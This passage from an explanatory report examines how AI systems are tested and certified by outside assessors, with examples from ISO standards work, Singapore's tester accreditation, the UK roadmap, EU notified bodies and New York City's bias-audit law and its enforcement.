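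Countries could accept each other's measurements without agreeing on thresholds. An authority could accept the 96.2% as accurate and still refuse the chatbot because its own minimum is 98%. Accepting another country's approval of a system would require a shared threshold, or at least trust in the other country's threshold. Recognizing measurements is therefore the more realistic first step.

### Progress on ISO/IEC 42119-8

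The most relevant international project is ISO/IEC 42119-8, which IMDA and EnterpriseSG describe as building on the AI Verify Toolkit and the Starter Kit. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN, gives the project's start date as 12 September 2025. Singapore promoted the project in April 2026, when it hosted a meeting of the international committee on AI standards. IMDA and EnterpriseSG expected more than 35 national bodies to attend.

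The standard is not finished. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* lists it as an approved work item for which a working group has prepared a draft. ISO plans to issue it as a technical specification, a type of document for subjects whose methods are still developing. Other parts of the series cover related subjects, including red teaming in Part 7. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* describes an overview of AI testing that should help organisations produce standardised test records. Authorities would need such records to compare results.

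Part 8 covers systems that take text prompts and produce text, so it wouldn't apply to a loan classifier or an image generator. Its scope includes methods for assessing quality and safety, ways to interpret the results, and good documentation practice. These could make two countries' tests of a chatbot much easier to compare. The scope doesn't mention minimum scores, so a company could probably follow the whole standard and still choose its own threshold.

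## Who carries out the checks

Even if every tester followed the same standard, customers would still want to know who had tested a system and who had paid for the testing. An employer that uses a CV-screening tool can run the checks itself or hire an outside firm. In some places, a public body may also check the tool.

| | Self-assessment | Paid third party | Public body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
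| Who chooses the scope | The organisation | Usually the client, unless a law sets it | The law and the public body |
| Who sees the system | The organisation's own staff | The testers, as far as the client and its vendors allow | Officials, as far as their legal powers allow |
| Who pays | The organisation | The organisation | Usually taxpayers |
| Who reads the result | The organisation and anyone it chooses to tell | The client and anyone it chooses to tell, unless a law requires publication | The public body, which may publish the result or act on it |

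Outside assessors are most useful for checking process evidence. A company's staff know whether its governance committee meets, but a customer can't tell whether their answer of "Yes" is accurate. An outside assessor can interview committee members separately and compare their accounts with the minutes.

Technical evidence depends less on who produces it, provided the tester saves the inputs and outputs so that others can repeat the test. But an employer that tests its own tool can run five tests and report only the best one. An outside firm can use cases the developer has never seen, though the client may limit the scope, for instance to applications in English. A public body can avoid that limit if it has the power to demand access and has staff who know what to look for.

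Demand for outside evidence is growing. *DSIT’s AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step*, from the technology trade association techUK, reports that investors ask for such evidence before they invest and that insurers consider it in coverage decisions.

### Singapore's accredited testers

Companies that want an outside test have to find a competent tester. When Singapore announced its AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026, the AI Verify Foundation said there was no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm, according to the country's Economic Development Board (EDB, 2026).

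The programme is for firms that sell technical testing of generative AI applications as a service. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* page lists what it assesses:

- **Technical competence:** whether the firm can deliver the specific tests it claims to offer, judged against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit.
- **Good standing:** its track record and its commitment to doing business in Singapore.
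- **Finances:** whether it is financially sustainable.
- **Operations:** whether it has the capacity to do the work.
- **Business scope:** whether its declared services match its actual capabilities.

Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which the firm has to apply for renewal. On 14 October 2026, IMDA named the first five accredited firms. Chee lists them as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

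The Foundation says that an accredited firm's assessment covers only an agreed set of risks and describes the system at the time of the test. It does not cover later updates, new kinds of risk or problems that arise when the client connects the system to other software. The client is responsible for deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. If a shop changes its chatbot's instructions a week after the test, the result may be out of date even though the tester's accreditation is valid for the rest of the year.

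The programme also has two gaps. It covers only generative AI, so it gives little help to a lender that uses logistic regression. The criteria the Foundation published before the launch cover competence and capacity but not independence from clients.

### The UK roadmap

The United Kingdom has a larger market and has moved more slowly towards accreditation. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, although independent assessors are a fairly small part of it.

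According to wildandempty's *Auditing AI Without Illusions*, the roadmap considers three ways to improve quality: recognised credentials for individual assessors, certification of their methods, and accreditation of firms. For now, it commits the government only to convening a consortium, developing a skills framework, studying what information assessors need, and setting up an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The consortium will also write a code of ethics, which is described as voluntary in *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* by BCS, a professional body for people who work in computing.

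It is less clear how firmly the present government supports the roadmap. The official page is now labelled as first published under the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026, but the label isn't a withdrawal notice, and the work continued in 2026. techUK's *One year on* (2026), a notice for an event on 28 September, describes a consortium that BCS chairs with DSIT's support. The roadmap is therefore best treated as an active programme that a new government could still change. For now, a British company looking for a tester has no official list like Singapore's.

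### Notified bodies in the European Union

The EU AI Act requires outside assessment for only a few systems. A provider of a high-risk biometric system can assess the system itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's specifications. Otherwise it needs a certificate from a notified body.

Notified bodies are often private companies that charge the provider for their work. They differ from ordinary consultants in three ways. A national authority designates them and can withdraw the designation. They must be independent of the provider and can't have helped design the system. And the Act sets the scope of the assessment, so the provider can't leave out an awkward requirement.

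Annex VII of the Act also combines process and technical evidence. The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and it can access the training and test data. If the provider's tests are unsatisfactory, the notified body carries out its own. It can request access to the model if other methods have proved insufficient.

A public supervisory authority, rather than a notified body, assesses biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use. This removes the commercial relationship, but it means that one part of the state assesses a system that another part will use.

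### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires independent testing of some hiring tools but doesn't require them to pass. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on its website and notify candidates.

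The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity and by combinations of the two, along with the impact ratios between groups. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with it, although the employer might be breaking other discrimination laws. The city agency that enforces the law, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), accepts complaints about missing audits, summaries and notices. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page doesn't list a bad result as grounds for a complaint.

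For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss differences at the cutoff the employer actually uses, which matter most. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 150 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, and the ratio is 0.33.

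### A search of 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers followed the law. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators searched for audits and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The 391 employers were a random sample from a list made up mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to other kinds of job.

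| Employers | Total | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, while others may have sent notices by email. An employer can also decide that its tool is outside the law because staff give more weight to another factor, and outsiders can't check this. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

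Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market fell below it. Several auditors also had clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Selective publication could easily explain the difference. Suppose 100 of 200 audited tools have a ratio below 0.8, and employers publish only 2% of those audits but 40% of the others. The public would see two audits with a ratio below 0.8 and 40 with a ratio of at least 0.8, so about 95% of the published audits would look good.

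Employers have a reason to behave this way. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a more expensive discrimination case. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer with a bad result has no clear way to fix the problem and be safe.

### Missing data in the published audits

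A larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), found problems within the audits. It covered 116 bias audits from 44 reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Most audits showed no violation of the four-fifths rule, but many tools could have violated it once the study accounted for applicants whose sex or race was missing from the data.

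An invented example shows how this can happen:

| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex recorded | 500 of 1,000 | 430 of 1,000 | 0.86 |
| Sex not recorded | 120 of 200 | 40 of 200 | Unknown to the auditor |
| All | 620 of 1,200 | 470 of 1,200 | 0.76 |

The auditor could calculate 0.86 without making any mistake, even though the tool's true ratio was below four-fifths.

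Gerchick and colleagues also noticed that some employers and auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so a job seeker could see this year's ratio but not whether it had improved.

### The state audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, examined policies and complaint records, and made test calls to 311, the city's public information line. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

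The Comptroller's staff also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems, including some with the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and the data they used. Nobody had fully investigated these potential violations, but the difference suggests that DCWP's reviews were superficial.

The 32 companies in the review came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. Those lists would not have included employers that had hidden a bad audit or never commissioned an audit. The review therefore provides little evidence about the employers most likely to be breaking the law.

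Mayuga (2025), then DCWP's commissioner, had already told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She also said it had received few complaints, which is weak evidence of compliance when applicants rarely know that a tool has assessed them and most test calls are misdirected.

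DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints and consult the city's technology office more often. But it declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, citing limited resources.

Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Law firms benefit from such warnings, but the added staff and funding address a weakness that DCWP had admitted.

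### When nobody has to act on a test

New York's law produced real measurements but lacked an effective process around the test. Employers largely decided for themselves whether the law covered them, there was no central record of audits, and nobody had to investigate or change a tool that produced a bad ratio.

Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to close. Wright and colleagues recommend defining the covered tools by their purpose, so that an employer can't escape the law by describing its decisions differently. They also recommend a common repository and suggest a minimum impact ratio. Since even a perfectly accurate tool can have an impact ratio below 0.8, a minimum would work better as a trigger for investigation than as an automatic ban.

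The law may still have done some good. Some employers may have looked closely at their tools for the first time because they had to commission an audit. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City, but that wouldn't necessarily reduce discrimination, since the people who replace a tool may be more biased.

### A design for third-party assurance

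Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed an assessment that covers both an organisation's process and the results. It has four parts:

1. A table of who is responsible for what, from executives and developers to users and the people the system affects.
2. Interview questions for each of these groups.
3. A grading table with four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and separate rows for process and outcomes.
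4. A template for the final report, with an overall rating and recommendations.

For example, one process row covers whether a team considered how its AI system would fit into existing work, and the matching outcome row covers whether the system does fit. A team that plans carefully could still get a high grade for process but a low one for outcome.

Kim and colleagues tried the design on two systems. They interviewed four people about a tool for labelling business documents at a large private company, and seven about a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. They also presented the design to six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance, most of whom worked in finance or the car industry.

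The interviews revealed problems that a technical test would have missed, because the company's document tool could have had an excellent accuracy score and still had them. The company had built the tool under pressure from executives to show that it was doing something with AI, and had not properly consulted the staff who would use it. One designer described the project as "building something that no one was asking for". Users received the tool badly, and the company never deployed it.

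The experts generally found the design clear and comprehensive, but they had seen only a ten-minute presentation of it. Some worried that assessors would reach inconsistent judgements. The interviews also left out people who needed housing, even though the design includes people the system affects.

The biggest limitation is that Kim and colleagues didn't collect the systems' data, performance results or documents, so they tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the part of the design that assesses outcomes. They describe their evidence as exploratory and say long-term studies would be needed to show whether the assessment improves AI systems. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the research centre that helped fund the work.

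### Whether paid assessors please their clients

An assessor that wants a client to hire it again has a reason to report favorable results. Suppose 70 of 100 hiring tools meet a fairness limit and 30 don't. A strict assessor passes the 70 and, by mistake, three of the 30, while a lenient assessor passes the 70 and 18 of the 30.

| Assessor | Tools passed | Share of passed tools that meet the limit |
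| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 73 | 96% |
| Lenient | 88 | 80% |

In this example, neither assessor fails a good tool, so a failing result is equally reliable from either. A failing result from a paid assessor therefore deserves a lot of weight.

Even when assessors are honest, clients can also cause the problem by commissioning several assessments and publishing only the favorable results. If a bad tool has a 10% chance of passing each strict assessment, an employer that commissions three independent assessments has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of getting at least one pass. A public register would help if assessors had to record each assessment before starting it, because readers could then see which results were missing.

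Most official remedies don't address this incentive directly. Singapore's accreditation and Britain's planned skills framework should make assessors more competent, but a competent firm can still want to keep a client. Local Law 144 bars auditors with a financial stake in the employer, but other auditors may still hope for repeat business. Singapore could use its annual renewals to put pressure on lenient firms, for example by repeating a sample of their tests and refusing to renew firms whose results it can't reproduce.

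The best evidence for a stronger remedy comes from a 2013 study of environmental auditors in India by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, which Wright and colleagues cite. Factories usually chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment in the state of Gujarat, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

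A city could run legally required bias audits in much the same way. Voluntary tests would be harder to run like this, because companies could decline to take part. One of the experts Kim and colleagues interviewed doubted that any organisation they had worked with would submit to outside assurance.

### Access and confidentiality

Outside testers often can't see enough of a system to assess it properly. Most employers in New York lease their hiring tools from vendors, so employers and their auditors usually lack direct access to the vendor's training data or software. Kim and colleagues had a similar problem and note that outcome data are often hard for third parties to obtain unless a law requires access.

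The access a tester needs depends on the test. A red teamer needs only a way to send prompts to a chatbot. Some testers can also examine finished software without its source code. According to Chee, the engineering company ST Engineering plans to do this in 2027 at a centre for robots and other autonomous systems. But a bias auditor needs records of applicants' sex and race, and someone trying to explain why a chatbot fails may need to see its instructions and filters.

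Companies object to giving testers access, saying that their code is a trade secret and their data include personal information. These concerns are legitimate, but they mostly justify controlling access, not refusing it. A tester can sign a confidentiality agreement or work on the company's own computers. The EU AI Act gives notified bodies both a right of access and a duty of confidentiality. The UK roadmap suggests technical tools for secure access, transparency standards and guidelines on sharing information, according to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*.

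Confidentiality becomes a problem when it also covers the findings. A lender has good reasons to hide its customers' incomes, but these don't justify hiding that its model wrongly refuses one group twice as often as another. A contract could protect the code and personal data while allowing the tester to publish the scope, methods and main results.

The tester should also be free to say what the client withheld. In the design by Kim and colleagues, systems that the assessor didn't have enough access to evaluate get the lowest overall rating. A company that refuses access would then get a visibly poor rating instead of a favourable report based on the few documents it shared.
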